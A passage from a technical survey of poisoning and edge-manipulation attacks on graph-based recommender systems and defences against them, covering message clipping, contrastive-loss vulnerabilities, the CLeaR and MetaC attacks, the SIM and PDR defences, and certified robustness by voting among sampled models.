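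In the earlier example of a test-time edge attack, the user's vector is (0.8, 0.4) and her two items have the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The attacker adds an edge to an item with the vector (−0.8, 0.6). The two genuine messages have length 0.45 and the false one has length 1.61. Without clipping, the rival item's lead over the target falls from 0.48 to 0.06 after one layer. With clipping at λ = 0.5, the genuine messages pass in full, the false one shrinks to 31 per cent of its length, and the lead falls to 0.35.

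Distance is an imperfect measure of dissimilarity because it also depends on the length of the vectors. Suppose a user has the vector (1, 0) and λ is 2. A popular item with the vector (4, 0) points in the same direction as the user, but the defence cuts its message by a third because it is at a distance of 3. An item with the vector (−1, 0) points in the opposite direction, yet its message passes in full because its distance is only 2. The right λ also depends on the scale of the embeddings. Stronger weight decay shortens them, so a platform that changes its weight decay has to tune λ again.

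### Why clipping is regularisation

Message passing makes connected nodes more alike, and clipping changes how strongly it does so for distant pairs. Consider a penalty on the distance across every edge of the graph:

$$H = \sum_{(u,i)} h\big(\lVert e_u - e_i \rVert\big), \qquad h(x) = \begin{cases} x^2/2 & \text{if } x \le \lambda \\ \lambda x - \lambda^2/2 & \text{if } x > \lambda \end{cases}$$

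The derivative of one term with respect to e_k is η_kj(e_k − e_j), which is the negative of the clipped message. Each layer of the defended model therefore moves each vector e_k by one gradient descent step on H, with step size 1/d_k.

The function h is the Huber penalty, which statisticians use to fit data with outliers. It is quadratic for close neighbours and linear for distant ones. With λ = 2, a distance of 1 gives a penalty of 0.5, the same as under a purely quadratic penalty, but a distance of 6 gives 10 instead of 18. Plain averaging corresponds to the quadratic penalty, under which a single very distant neighbour can dominate the result.

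Unlike weight decay, which is a term in the training loss, the Huber penalty is part of the calculation that turns starting embeddings into final ones. It still acts as regularisation, because the model trains through the layers that do this calculation and can only produce final embeddings that those layers allow. The penalty encourages the embeddings at the two ends of an edge to be similar, but allows a few large differences.

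### How far an attack can move a score

Xu and colleagues prove a limit for test-time edge attacks. Let D_l be the greatest distance the attack moves any node's vector at layer l, and let the attacker change at most a fraction ε of the edges at each node.

The changed edges can move a node by at most 2λε at the next layer. Each clipped message has length λ or less, so the added and deleted messages account for up to λε. The change in d_k also alters the weights of the other messages, which accounts for up to another λε.

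On an unchanged edge, both ends may already have moved by D_l, so the difference between them can change by 2D_l. Clipping never increases this change, because shortening two vectors to a common maximum length cannot move them further apart. The node's own vector, which the layer carries forward, contributes another D_l. Adding everything up gives

$$D_{l+1} \le 2\lambda\varepsilon + 3D_l$$

The attack leaves the starting embeddings alone, so D₀ = 0. The limit is then 2λε after one layer and 8λε after two. Averaging over the starting embeddings and the two layers gives

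$$\lVert \hat e_k - e_k \rVert \le \frac{0 + 2 + 8}{3}\,\lambda\varepsilon = \frac{10}{3}\,\lambda\varepsilon$$

When a user's vector moves by some distance, the score of an item whose vector has length 1 changes by at most that distance, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

With the default settings, λ = 2 and ε = 0.6, the limit is 4. Xu and colleagues state their theorem for the logarithm of σ(ŷ), so σ(ŷ) itself could grow by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55. If the score ŷ of an item with σ(ŷ) = 0.01 rose by 4, σ(ŷ) would rise to 0.36. With three layers, the limit on the change in score rises to 10.8.

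This guarantee adds nothing for short embeddings unless λ and ε are small. If the user's vector also has length 1 before and after the attack, every score lies between −1 and 1, so no attack could change a score by more than 2, even without a defence. Two vectors of length 1 are also never more than 2 apart, so a threshold of 2 would not shorten any message between them. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, however, the limit is only 0.17.

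The limit is so high partly because of the factor of three. When no message exceeds λ, a layer is a plain average, which cannot move further than the vector in it that moved most. The factor then falls to one and the limit to 2λε, or 2.4 with the default settings, so the true limit may be well below 4.

Two simplifications in the proof can make its bound too low. First, the proof assumes that attackers mostly add edges. If an attacker instead deletes 60 per cent of a node's edges, d_k shrinks and the term 2λε becomes about 2.5 times as large. Second, the last step holds the item's vector fixed. If the user's and the item's vectors both have length 1 and can each move by 4, the same reasoning allows the score to change by up to 4 + 4 + 16 = 24.

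The budget has to hold at every node, which is hard to satisfy for obscure items. The attack by Fang and colleagues on Amazon Instant Video multiplied an average target's number of edges by about 12, which corresponds to an ε of 11.

That attack was also a poisoning attack, and the theorem does not cover poisoning because it treats the trained embeddings as fixed. Poisoning changes the starting embeddings, so D₀ is no longer zero. A shift of length s in them adds at most 13s/3 to the limit for a two-layer model, but the theorem does not limit s. Retraining may also make a false edge harder to recognise. Training with the BPR loss raises the score of every recorded interaction, so it tends to bring the embeddings at the two ends of the edge closer together. After enough training, the message along a false edge may be shorter than λ and pass in full.

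### Results against the greedy attack

Xu and colleagues tested the defence with the same 60 user-item pairs per dataset as before, a budget of 0.6 and λ = 2. For comparison they used SGL, which trains on graphs with randomly dropped edges. The table shows the average deviation rate under the black-box greedy attack, with the share of successful attacks in brackets:

| Dataset | LightGCN | SGL | Clipped messages |
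|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | −0.817 (65%) | −0.412 (17%) | −0.180 (0%) |
| Gowalla | −0.697 (23%) | −0.286 (8%) | −0.106 (0%) |
| Yelp2018 | −0.654 (22%) | −0.249 (7%) | −0.089 (0%) |

Clipping reduced the deviation to between 14 and 22 per cent of its original size. On LastFM, the average deviation would move an item from 100th place to 18th in the ordinary model, but only to 82nd in the defended one. SGL achieved about half to two thirds of the possible reduction, although it was designed for natural noise, not deliberate manipulation. The defence also helped against the gradient attack.

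Because the threshold for success is 0.8, some targets may have entered users' lists even when the success rate is zero. A deviation of −0.18 is enough to move an item from 24th place to 20th. Zero successes in 60 pairs per dataset is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent.

When Xu and colleagues varied the budget from 0 to 1.0, the deviation in the defended model grew roughly in proportion to ε, as the theoretical limit does. It also grew roughly in proportion to λ. This agreement supports the general form of the theorem but doesn't tighten the limit of 4.

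### Accuracy and computation

A lower threshold makes the model more robust but less accurate. On both LastFM and Gowalla, Recall@20 and NDCG@20 tended to rise as λ increased, but the attack also became more effective. Xu and colleagues chose λ = 2 as a compromise that kept both accuracy and robustness "at a relatively high level". They plot the trade-off but give no figures for the accuracy lost at that setting, so a platform would have to measure that loss on its own data.

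At λ = 0, the deviation on LastFM was close to zero because the formula gives every message a length of zero, and each layer therefore returns the starting embeddings unchanged. The model is then ordinary matrix factorisation, and changing an edge after training has no effect on it. It is no safer from fake users, though, because their clicks still enter the training loss.

The defence adds no trainable parameters. Computing a distance for every edge at every layer takes about as much work as passing the messages, so it roughly doubles the computation in a full pass through the layers. Xu and colleagues found that final performance did not drop when they computed the coefficients only for the first batch of each pass through the training data, a change that removes most of the extra work.

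Averages over all users may also hide a loss of accuracy for people with varied tastes. Suppose a user's vector is (1, 0), and she has 20 cookbooks with that same vector and five chess books with the vector (0, 1). The distance from her vector to each chess book's is 1.41. Without clipping, one layer moves her vector to (0.81, 0.19), and another chess book scores 0.19 for her. With λ = 0.5, her vector moves only to (0.93, 0.07), and the chess book scores 0.07. Clipping would have the same effect if the five chess books were false edges. Someone who has just taken up a new interest would have the same problem, because her first few clicks are far from the rest of her history. Comparing accuracy for users with narrow and broad histories at several values of λ would show how serious the problem is.

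### When the attacker plans for clipping

The attacker in these tests planned every change on an undefended two-layer LightGCN. Some of the protection may therefore come from false edges that were well chosen for the surrogate but badly chosen for the defended model. (An adaptive attack would include the coefficient η in its search.)

In the worked example, clipping changes which edge is best for the attacker. Without clipping, the edge to the distant item (−0.8, 0.6) reduces the rival's lead by 0.42, while an edge to an item with the target's own vector, (0, 1), reduces it by 0.30. With clipping (λ = 0.5), both messages have the same length, so only their direction matters. The edge to the distant item then reduces the lead by 0.13, and the other edge reduces it by 0.15.

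This small difference adds up over a long history. For a user with 34 genuine items of the same kind, an attacker on the undefended model needs about 14 false edges to put the target ahead. With λ = 0.5, an attacker who keeps choosing distant items needs about 410, but one who has adapted to the defence needs about 140. Testing against only the first attacker would make the defence look nearly three times as strong as it is. A budget of 0.6 allows only 20 false edges, so in this example clipping still works against the adapted attacker.

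That conclusion depends on λ being small compared with the distances between vectors. At λ = 2, the defence would not shorten any message in the example, and 14 false edges would again be enough. An adaptive attack also takes more computation, because the clipped weights change with the embeddings at every layer. The greedy search relies on fixed weights that it can update with little computation after each trial.

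### Scoring edges by robustness

The distance between two vectors describes only one edge. A score based on the whole graph can show whether a model separates two nodes that are joined in the graph. *SPADE* (2021) introduced such a score to measure the robustness of machine learning models in general. Yongyu Wang's *Improving Graph Neural Networks via Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2024) uses this score to find the parts of a graph where noisy edges do the most harm.

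The calculation compares two graphs over the same nodes. The input graph contains the original edges, and the output graph links each node to its nearest neighbours in the vectors that the trained model produces. The Laplacian L of a graph is its diagonal matrix of degrees minus its adjacency matrix. If x assigns a number to every node, xᵀLx is the sum of the squared differences across all edges. The method looks for vectors x that make

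$$\frac{x^T L_{in}\, x}{x^T L_{out}\, x}$$

as large as possible. Such an x differs sharply across some edges of the input graph but hardly at all between neighbours in the output graph. The solutions are the leading eigenvectors v_r of the matrix L_out⁺L_in, where L_out⁺ is the pseudoinverse of L_out, and their eigenvalues κ_r give the size of the ratio. The score of an edge between nodes i and j is then

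$$s_{ij} = \sum_r \kappa_r\, \big(v_r(i) - v_r(j)\big)^2$$

In an example graph of four users, edges join 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 4. The model's output keeps users 1 and 2 close, and users 3 and 4 close, but gives the connection between 2 and 3 a weight of only 0.1. The leading eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 10 and assigns ½ to users 1 and 2 and −½ to users 3 and 4. With this eigenvector alone, the edge between users 2 and 3 scores 10 and the other two score 0.

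A high score therefore marks an edge whose ends are close in the input but far apart in the output. *SPADE* shows that, with a suitable measure of distance, the score grows with the cube of this stretching, so doubling the stretch multiplies the score by eight. The score indicates how sensitive the model is around an edge, and a genuine but unusual connection can score as high as a false one.

In the 2024 version of his work, Wang averages the scores of each node's edges and keeps the 40 per cent of nodes with the lowest averages. He trains a graph network on these nodes alone, then assigns every other node to the class whose centre is nearest. On the Cora citation network, accuracy rose from 80.4 to 91.1 per cent. The test included no attack, and Wang does not state whether the 91.1 per cent covers all nodes or only the selected ones, which are probably easier to classify. The result is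 weak evidence for a defence, and the task was classification rather than recommendation.

A revision from December 2025 turns to user-based collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating from the ratings of similar users. The graph there joins users directly to each other. The method scores these edges and weakens the non-robust ones when the system makes its predictions. In a simple system of this kind, the predicted rating is

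$$\hat r_{ui} = \frac{\sum_v w_{uv}\, s'_{uv}\, r_{vi}}{\sum_v w_{uv}\, s'_{uv}}$$

where s′ is the similarity between two users, and a weight w below 1 reduces the influence of a non-robust edge. If two equally similar neighbours rate an item 5 and 1, the prediction is 3. Reducing the weight of the first neighbour to 0.2 lowers the prediction to 1.67. Whether this improves accuracy depends on whether the weakened neighbour is misleading or merely has unusual tastes.

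Fake users who copy genuine profiles would probably escape this defence. In the example by Burke and colleagues, one of Eve's fake users matches Alice exactly. A model that places users by their ratings would put the two close together in its output, so the edge between them would have a low score. The method is better suited to edges that join people with little in common, which clipping also affects most.

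The score could in principle be applied to a user-item graph, because the Laplacian does not require all nodes to be of the same type. The output graph could join users and items whose final embeddings are close, and the platform could use the scores to reduce edge weights in message passing. Wang gives a computing time of order n log n for the neighbour graph and nearly linear time for the scores, which would be manageable for Gowalla's 71,000 nodes. But a user's nearest neighbours may all be other users, and LightGCN ranks by inner product rather than distance. An output graph built from distances could therefore give a high score to an edge between a user and a popular item with a long vector, even when the model ranks that item first for that user.

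## Contrastive losses and promotion attacks

SGL withstood edge changes better than LightGCN in tests by Xu and colleagues. It differs from LightGCN by adding a contrastive loss to the training objective. This loss is a form of regularisation because it restricts how the model can arrange its embeddings, regardless of the interaction data. Contrastive losses often improve accuracy, but two studies by the same group found that they also make it easier for fake users to promote obscure items.

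### Two views of each node

SGL, the model from *Self-supervised Graph Learning for Recommendation* (2020), makes two altered copies of the user-item graph during training. It can do this in three ways. Node dropout deletes each node with a fixed probability, together with its edges. Edge dropout deletes individual edges, and the random-walk version deletes a different set of edges at each layer. Message passing over the two copies gives every node p two vectors, known as views. Scaled to length 1, they are z′_p and z″_p, and the contrastive loss is

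$$L_{cl} = -\sum_p \ln \frac{\exp(z'_p \cdot z''_p / \tau)}{\sum_n \exp(z'_p \cdot z''_n / \tau)}$$

The model minimises L_rec + ωL_cl, where L_rec is the BPR loss and ω sets the weight of the contrastive loss L_cl. The numerator of L_cl pulls the two views of a node together, and the denominator pushes different nodes apart. *Towards Mitigating Dimensional Collapse of Representations in Collaborative Filtering* (2023) states that the loss in SGL compares users only with other users, and that a matching term compares items only with other items.

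The temperature τ, often set to 0.2, determines how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar nodes. At τ = 0.2, the loss pushes away a node with a cosine similarity of 0.5 about 148 times as hard as one with a similarity of −0.5. At τ = 1, the ratio is only 2.7.

SimGCL, from *Are Graph Augmentations Necessary?* (2021), creates the views by adding random noise to the embeddings, without changing the graph. *XSimGCL* (2022) simplifies the computation further. Both models perturb embeddings, as APR does, but in random directions instead of the most harmful one. *SGCL* (2025) describes another variant, LightGCL, which builds its second view from a singular value decomposition of the graph. *SGCL* criticises all these designs for needing extra graph encoders and manual tuning of ω, and aims to unify the two losses.

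### More exposure for obscure items

*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) compares LightGCN with these three models and SSL4Rec, which applies a contrastive loss to item features. There was one fake user for every hundred real ones, and none had more interactions than the average real user. The table shows the target items' percentage hit ratio in lists of fifty under two attacks, one in which fake users click on random items and CLeaR, the group's own attack. DouBan contains film ratings, and Epinions contains product reviews.

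| Model | DouBan: random | DouBan: CLeaR | Epinions: random | Epinions: CLeaR | MovieLens-1M: random | MovieLens-1M: CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| SSL4Rec | 0.19 | 1.81 | 0.82 | 5.56 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| SGL | 0.38 | 1.01 | 1.51 | 4.15 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| SimGCL | 0.58 | 1.59 | 1.17 | 3.42 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| XSimGCL | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 4.70 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

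The full experiment covers nine attacks and four datasets. In all 144 comparisons, the contrastive model had a higher hit ratio than LightGCN. The difference was sometimes tiny, as for SGL under random clicks on MovieLens-1M. On the Yelp dataset, every hit ratio was below 0.03 per cent.

On DouBan and Epinions, the targets' hit ratio in the contrastive models was at most 0.02 per cent before the attack, so a tendency to show obscure items more often even without an attack does not explain the results on those datasets. Overall recall stayed stable under random clicks.

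Wang, Gao and colleagues repeated the test with random clicks in *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, adding the Gowalla dataset and a newer contrastive model, RecDCL. The contrastive models were again more vulnerable than LightGCN.

### What a flatter spectrum does

Both papers attribute the result to how the two losses arrange the embeddings. BPR's bias towards popular items pulls user embeddings towards those items and pushes the embeddings of obscure items away. The contrastive loss counteracts this clustering by spreading the embeddings out.

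Singular values measure how the embeddings spread across different directions. A singular value decomposition splits the table of embeddings into perpendicular directions, and the square of each singular value is the total squared length of the embeddings along one direction. The spectrum is the list of singular values from largest to smallest. If the first value is much larger than the rest, most embeddings lie close to a single line.

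Suppose two users have the vector (3, 1) and two have (3, −1). The first number measures how much they like popular films, and the second is positive if they like horror and negative if they dislike it. The matrix of user vectors has singular values 6 and 2. A popular film with the vector (2, 0) scores 6 for everyone, while an obscure horror film with the vector (0.5, 2) scores 3.5 for the horror fans. Flattening the spectrum without changing the total squared length changes the user vectors to (2.24, 2.24) and (2.24, −2.24), and both singular values become 4.47. The popular film now scores 4.5 for everyone and the obscure film scores 5.6 for the horror fans, so the obscure film ranks first for them.

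This can be an improvement if the horror fans would like the film. But the item an attacker promotes is usually obscure too, and it benefits in the same way. In experiments on DouBan, Epinions and Gowalla, LightGCN's singular values dropped sharply after the first few, while those of the contrastive models declined more gradually.

Wang, Gao and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let s_j be the j-th singular value of one view multiplied by the j-th singular value of the other. For N users and items, the average loss per node then has the limit

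$$\frac{L_{cl}}{N} < \max_j s_j - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j s_j + \ln N$$

The proof sets τ to 1 and assumes that the two views have the same singular vectors. It also assumes that the views are aligned closely enough that no two different nodes are more similar than the best-matched pair of views. If the vectors have length 1 and the views are nearly identical, the middle term is then fixed at about 1. Only the first term can vary, and it is smallest when all singular values are equal.

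The theorem is weak evidence that training flattens the spectrum, because the limit is so high. DouBan has 39,652 users and items, and the models use 128 dimensions, so the limit is at least 319. When the views coincide, however, the loss per node at τ = 1 cannot exceed ln N, or 10.6. A model could therefore lower its loss without lowering the limit. The measured spectra are better evidence, but they show only that flatness and exposure occur together.

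### The CLeaR attack

CLeaR tries to flatten the spectrum further while promoting its targets. It follows the usual two-level scheme for poisoning. The attacker has full access to the model and maximises L_D + αL_R, where

$$L_D = -\frac{\lVert E\,v\,v^T \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad v = E^T E\,x, \qquad L_R = \sum_{u,\,t} g(\hat y_{ut} - \hat y_{uK})$$

Here E is the embedding table, x is a random vector, and ŷ_uK is the score of the last non-target item in user u's list.

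L_D penalises the length of the embeddings along v, which is x multiplied by EᵀE. This multiplication weights each direction by its squared singular value, so v lies close to the leading direction. In the film example, x = (1, 1) gives v = (36, 4). Using v avoids computing a full decomposition, which would be slow and numerically unstable to differentiate.

L_R rewards a target for overtaking the last item in the list. The function g(x) is x for positive values and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, so its slope is nearly zero for users whose lists the target has little chance of entering. After each round, every fake user clicks on the items whose embeddings are closest to its own, as well as on targets. (The printed algorithm says to minimise the attack loss, which would reverse both effects.)

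L_D and L_R work better together than alone. Adding L_D to L_R raised the hit ratio by 13 to 98 per cent across the four contrastive models on DouBan and Epinions. With L_D alone, CLeaR beat random clicks in only five of the eight combinations of model and dataset. A flatter spectrum therefore seems to help an attack that already promotes the target, but has no reliable effect by itself.

CLeaR needs less computation than other optimised attacks. One attack on SGL with the DouBan dataset took 885 seconds, while the other learned attacks in the timing test took 1,223 to 7,654 seconds. Random clicks took seven seconds. CLeaR also works without access to the victim model. With NGCF as the surrogate, it kept 77 to 92 per cent of the hit ratio it achieved on DouBan with white-box access.

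### SIM: finding the target and pushing it away

Removing the contrastive loss would lose its accuracy gains, so Wang, Gao and colleagues keep it and add a defence called SIM (Spectral Irregularity Mitigation). After each pass through the training data, SIM approximates every item's embedding using only the k leading directions. The error δ_i is the distance between item i's embedding and its approximation. SIM flags the item if δ_i is at least the average error plus γ standard deviations.

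Clicks from fake users tie a target item to an unnaturally broad set of people, so the leading directions should fit its embedding poorly. In tests with XSimGCL under the CLeaR attack, targets had visibly higher errors than normal items. Wang, Gao and colleagues argue that these errors distinguish targets less well without a contrastive loss, because a single dominant direction also fits many normal items poorly.

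In the next pass, SIM adds a penalty for the set F of flagged items:

$$L_{mit} = \frac{1}{|F|\,m} \sum_{i \in F}\; \sum_{u \in \text{top-}m(i)} \cos(e_i, e_u)$$

The defence pushes each flagged item away from the m users most similar to it. Wang, Gao and colleagues prefer this to deleting the items because many of them are genuine. The obscure horror film above would also have a large error if k were 1. If the errors were normally distributed, γ = 1 would flag about 5,800 of DouBan's 36,821 films to catch ten targets.

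The defence was tested with the same limits on fake users as before and ten targets from the least popular 80 per cent of items. These are the results under CLeaR, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset (users) | Model | Target hit ratio at 50: without SIM | With SIM | Recall@50: without SIM | With SIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DouBan (2,831) | SGL | 0.301% | 0% | 0.133 | 0.146 |
| | XSimGCL | 0.359% | 0% | 0.147 | 0.149 |
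| Epinions (46,846) | SGL | 2.464% | 2.162% | 0.240 | 0.243 |
| | XSimGCL | 1.640% | 1.440% | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Gowalla (18,737) | SGL | 0.189% | 0.027% | 0.187 | 0.189 |
| | XSimGCL | 0.147% | 0.030% | 0.188 | 0.194 |

SIM also lowered the hit ratio of five other attacks on every dataset and model. The drops to zero on DouBan are small in absolute terms, since 0.359 per cent of its users is only ten people. On Epinions, where XSimGCL showed a target to roughly 770 people, SIM lowered the hit ratio by only 12 per cent.

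Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the weak result on Epinions to sparse data, where separating an item from its closest users also breaks genuine links. The flags must have covered the targets, because the hit ratio fell to zero on every dataset when they deleted all flagged items. Poor detection therefore does not explain the result. One possible cause is that the penalty applies to only m users per item. Training brings the fake users close to the targets they click on, and a budget of 1 per cent allows 468 fake users on Epinions but only 28 on DouBan. If m is small, many of the users that SIM separates from a target may be fake.

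Deleting the flagged items also lowered XSimGCL's recall by 6 to 12 per cent, which confirms that many of them were useful. Another test skipped SIM's detection step and applied the penalty to 500 randomly chosen obscure items. The attack kept more than 90 per cent of its hit ratio, but recall still rose by more than half as much as it did with full SIM. Most of SIM's gain in recall therefore has little to do with stopping the attack. All these recall figures come from poisoned data, so SIM's effect on accuracy on clean data remains unknown.

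Both γ and the weight of L_mit need careful tuning. A higher γ causes more targets to be missed, and the hit ratio started to rise once γ exceeded 3 on DouBan and 1 on the other datasets. A very low γ lowered recall substantially on Epinions. Recall stayed stable on all three datasets while the weight of L_mit was below 0.2, but fell sharply when the weight was much larger.

None of the six attacks takes SIM into account. An adaptive attacker could add the target's error δ_t to the attack loss and choose fake clicks that keep the target close to the leading directions. This might reduce the promotion, but nobody has measured by how much.

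### Edge changes and fake users

SGL's resistance to edge changes is compatible with its exposure to fake users, since the two were tested differently. Xu and colleagues altered edges around one user of a trained model and measured how far one item moved relative to its old rank. Wang, Yin and colleagues added fake users before training and counted how many people had an obscure target item in their top fifty. Xu and colleagues also planned their attack on a LightGCN surrogate, whereas CLeaR had full access to each model in the main comparison, so some of SGL's resistance may come from the attack transferring poorly.

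SGL learns vectors that change little when some edges are removed, so altering a few edges should shift a user's vector less. But SGL cannot distinguish real edges from fake ones. If the training data contain fake clicks, many of them remain in both copies of the graph after dropout, and the contrastive loss then helps the model learn a stable vector for the target item that reflects those clicks.

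Whether an attack gets an item recommended also depends on the item's starting rank. Suppose an obscure item ranks 5,000th for a LightGCN user and an attack gives it a deviation rate of −0.8. The item rises to 1,000th, still too low to appear in a list of fifty recommendations. If the same item starts at 80th in a contrastive model, a deviation rate of only −0.4 moves it to 48th and onto the list.

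The most useful independent evidence, from Xie and colleagues, is slightly against the idea that contrastive losses make promotion attacks easier. When they tested RevAdv on MovieLens-1M, the hit ratio in lists of ten rose by 22 per cent for LightGCN and by 18 per cent for SGL, which adds a contrastive loss. However, they chose their five targets at random instead of from the obscure items, and a contrastive loss might make only obscure items easier to promote. The WRMF surrogate could also explain the difference, because it doesn't closely resemble either victim model.

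To find out which effect dominates, researchers could train the same model with ω at zero and at several higher values, retuning the other settings each time. They would attack every version by adding fake users before training and, separately, by changing edges after training. Each attack would need full access to the version under attack, and the promoted items should include popular and obscure ones. Recording each promoted item's rank for every user, with and without the attack, would provide both measures from the same runs.

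If a higher ω reduced the rank shifts but let fake users put obscure targets into more recommendation lists, the targets' better starting position would outweigh the added stability. The stability would matter more if the targets also appeared in fewer lists. Repeating the test with only the attraction between views, then with only the repulsion between nodes, would show whether a platform could keep the stability without the extra exposure.

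## Detecting fake users and proving bounds

Most of the defences so far limit how false data affect a model without identifying the accounts that supplied them. As an alternative to regularisation, a platform can try to identify the fake users and give their ratings less weight. It can also train thousands of models on random samples of its users and combine their outputs, so that a few fake accounts provably cannot change all of the final recommendations.

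### Weighting users by honesty

Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, introduced GraphRfi, which trains a recommender and a fraud classifier together. The recommender uses one layer of message passing to predict star ratings. Each user's starting vector contains statistics about their behaviour, such as the number of products they have rated and the number of days between their first and last ratings. The classifier estimates the probability h_u that user u is genuine from the user's vector and the recommender's error in predicting their ratings, on the theory that genuine users are more predictable.

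The two parts share the loss

$$L = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,i)} h_u\,(\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui})^2 \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_u \ln P(y_u)$$

where |𝓔| is the number of ratings, M is the number of users, and P(y_u) is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, "genuine" or "fraudster". If h_u is 0.1, the user's ratings count for a tenth of their normal weight. The labels are essential, because without the second term the model could reduce the loss to zero by distrusting everyone.

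On a Yelp dataset in which 30 per cent of users were fraudsters, GraphRfi's prediction error was 0.8 per cent lower than that of matrix factorisation when the training data contained no fraudsters, and 15.5 per cent lower when it contained all the fraudsters. The classifier's F1 score was 0.99 on Yelp and 0.98 on Amazon film and TV reviews. However, the Amazon labels depend on the share of readers who found a user's reviews helpful, and the classifier's listed input features include that share. Unless the researchers left that feature out, the classifier could derive the labels from its input.

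The GraphRfi tests also used known fraudsters' ratings, rewritten to imitate three simple shilling attacks. In one of these, the hate attack, each fake user gives the target the lowest rating and everything else the highest. These patterns are fixed, so the tests do not show what happens when an attacker plans an attack to evade GraphRfi.

### How MetaC defeats GraphRfi

*Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) presents such an attack, called MetaC. The attacker knows all the data and the recommendation algorithm. MetaC represents each possible fake rating by five probabilities, one for each number of stars. It trains the model for 100 steps, adds up the derivatives of the attack loss over those steps, adjusts the probabilities once, and repeats. At the end, each fake user keeps the 15 ratings with the highest probabilities.

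In the main experiments, the platform had correctly labelled 30 per cent of the fake users before training and had labelled the rest as genuine. GraphRfi continued to give the correctly labelled ones a high probability of being fake. But the probability it gave the others fell throughout training, until it was almost as low as for genuine users. The second term of the loss encourages this, because it trains the classifier to agree with the labels. An attacker therefore only has to get fake users past the initial screening.

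On YelpCHI, a dataset with 38,063 reviewers of 201 restaurants and hotels in Chicago, a budget of 1 per cent means about 380 fake users. About 270 of them would keep nearly their full weight. MetaC promoted its targets more strongly than the other attacks on GraphRfi in every case tested.

### Treating labels as uncertain

The same study proposes a defence called PDR, which treats each label as a starting estimate. A user labelled genuine begins with a 20 per cent probability of being fake, and a user labelled fake begins with a 1 per cent probability of being genuine. Let p_u(c) be this starting probability for class c and q_u(c) the classifier's own estimate. PDR replaces the second term of GraphRfi's loss with

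$$L_{IP} = \sum_u \sum_c q_u(c)\, \ln \frac{Q(c)}{p_u(c)}, \qquad Q(c) = \sum_v q_v(c)$$

and uses q_u(genuine) as the weight of the user's ratings. Once the classifier separates the labelled groups well enough, PDR also revises the starting probabilities in small steps. If the classifier is 90 per cent sure that a user labelled genuine is fake, for example, one step raises that user's starting probability of being fake from 0.2 to 0.235.

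The formula implies that the starting probabilities must suit the dataset. For a user labelled genuine, the loss pushes the prediction towards "fake" only while Q(fake)/0.2 is less than Q(genuine)/0.8, that is, while the model's estimated share of fake users is below a fifth. Known fraudsters already make up about 20 per cent of YelpCHI and 50 per cent of Movies, the study's Amazon dataset. On Movies, the loss therefore tends to push undetected fake users back towards "genuine".

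Lai and colleagues also applied PDR to matrix factorisation. The table shows the target items' average hit ratio in top-ten lists, as a percentage, when there is one fake user for every 100 real ones. PoisonT is an earlier attack that trains a poisoned model to choose the fake users' other ratings. The "fixed labels" column gives results for a method that uses the same classifier as PDR but treats the labels as correct, as GraphRfi does.

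| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Fixed labels | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpCHI (21.4 without an attack) | PoisonT | 30.2 | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| | MetaC | 70.1 | 33.9 | 30.9 |
| Movies (18.3 without an attack) | PoisonT | 35.2 | 28.2 | 20.0 |
| | MetaC | 60.6 | 56.3 | 53.9 |

On YelpCHI, PDR removed about 80 per cent of MetaC's gain, but the classifier with fixed labels removed 74 per cent. Most of the protection therefore came from having a fraud classifier at all. On Movies, PDR removed 90 per cent of PoisonT's gain but only 16 per cent of MetaC's.

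The Movies results may depend on very few items. A hit ratio of 18.3 per cent is very high for randomly chosen targets in a catalogue of 71,187 items. With lists of fifty, the ratio was 20.0 per cent, the same average as if one of the five targets appeared in every user's list and the other four appeared in none.

In the same study, PDR protected GraphRfi better than adversarial training did. Deleting the 30 per cent of fake users that the platform had identified sometimes worked worse than keeping them, because the classifier had fewer examples to learn from. The researchers measured only the targets' hit ratios, so PDR's effect on clean accuracy is unknown.

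### Adaptive attacks

GraphRfi's history shows why a defence needs testing against adaptive attacks, which are planned with that defence in mind. Let H(R) be the target's hit ratio in the defended model when the attacker adds the fake data R, and let R₀ be the data planned against an undefended model. Then

$$H(R_0) \;\le\; \max_R H(R)$$

where the maximum covers all fake data within the same budget. A test with R₀ alone measures the left side, but the platform needs to know the right side. The defence may have removed the weakness that R₀ exploits and left another open.

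Lai and colleagues justify assuming a powerful attacker by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the security rule that a system should remain safe even if the opponent knows how it works. The rule is sensible for recommenders because researchers publish their defences and employees take what they know to new jobs.

MetaC is only partly adaptive. Its training loss, as printed, leaves out the honesty weights h_u, so the attacker optimises against GraphRfi's recommender and relies on wrong labels to get past the classifier. An attacker could go further by adding the classifier's fraud score for the fake users to the attack loss and choosing ratings that keep that score low. The same change would give a harder test of PDR, since MetaC as described does not use PDR's probabilities. It would also restrict which ratings the fake users can give, and might weaken the promotion. It is not known how much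 of PDR's protection would remain.

A failed adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is safe, because a better attacker may succeed later. In *PORE*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe the result as a cat-and-mouse game between attacks and defences. They try to end it with certified robustness, a guarantee that covers every possible attack within a stated budget.

### Voting among models trained on samples

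PORE draws a random sample of s users, trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone, and repeats this many times. By default, each base model votes for one item for each user in its sample. Each user's final list contains the N items with the most votes.

A small sample often contains no fake users, and a model trained on it is then unaffected by the attack. For MovieLens-100k, which has 943 users, a sample of 200 has a 79 per cent chance of excluding a single fake user. The chance of excluding all the fake users falls to 9 per cent when there are ten.

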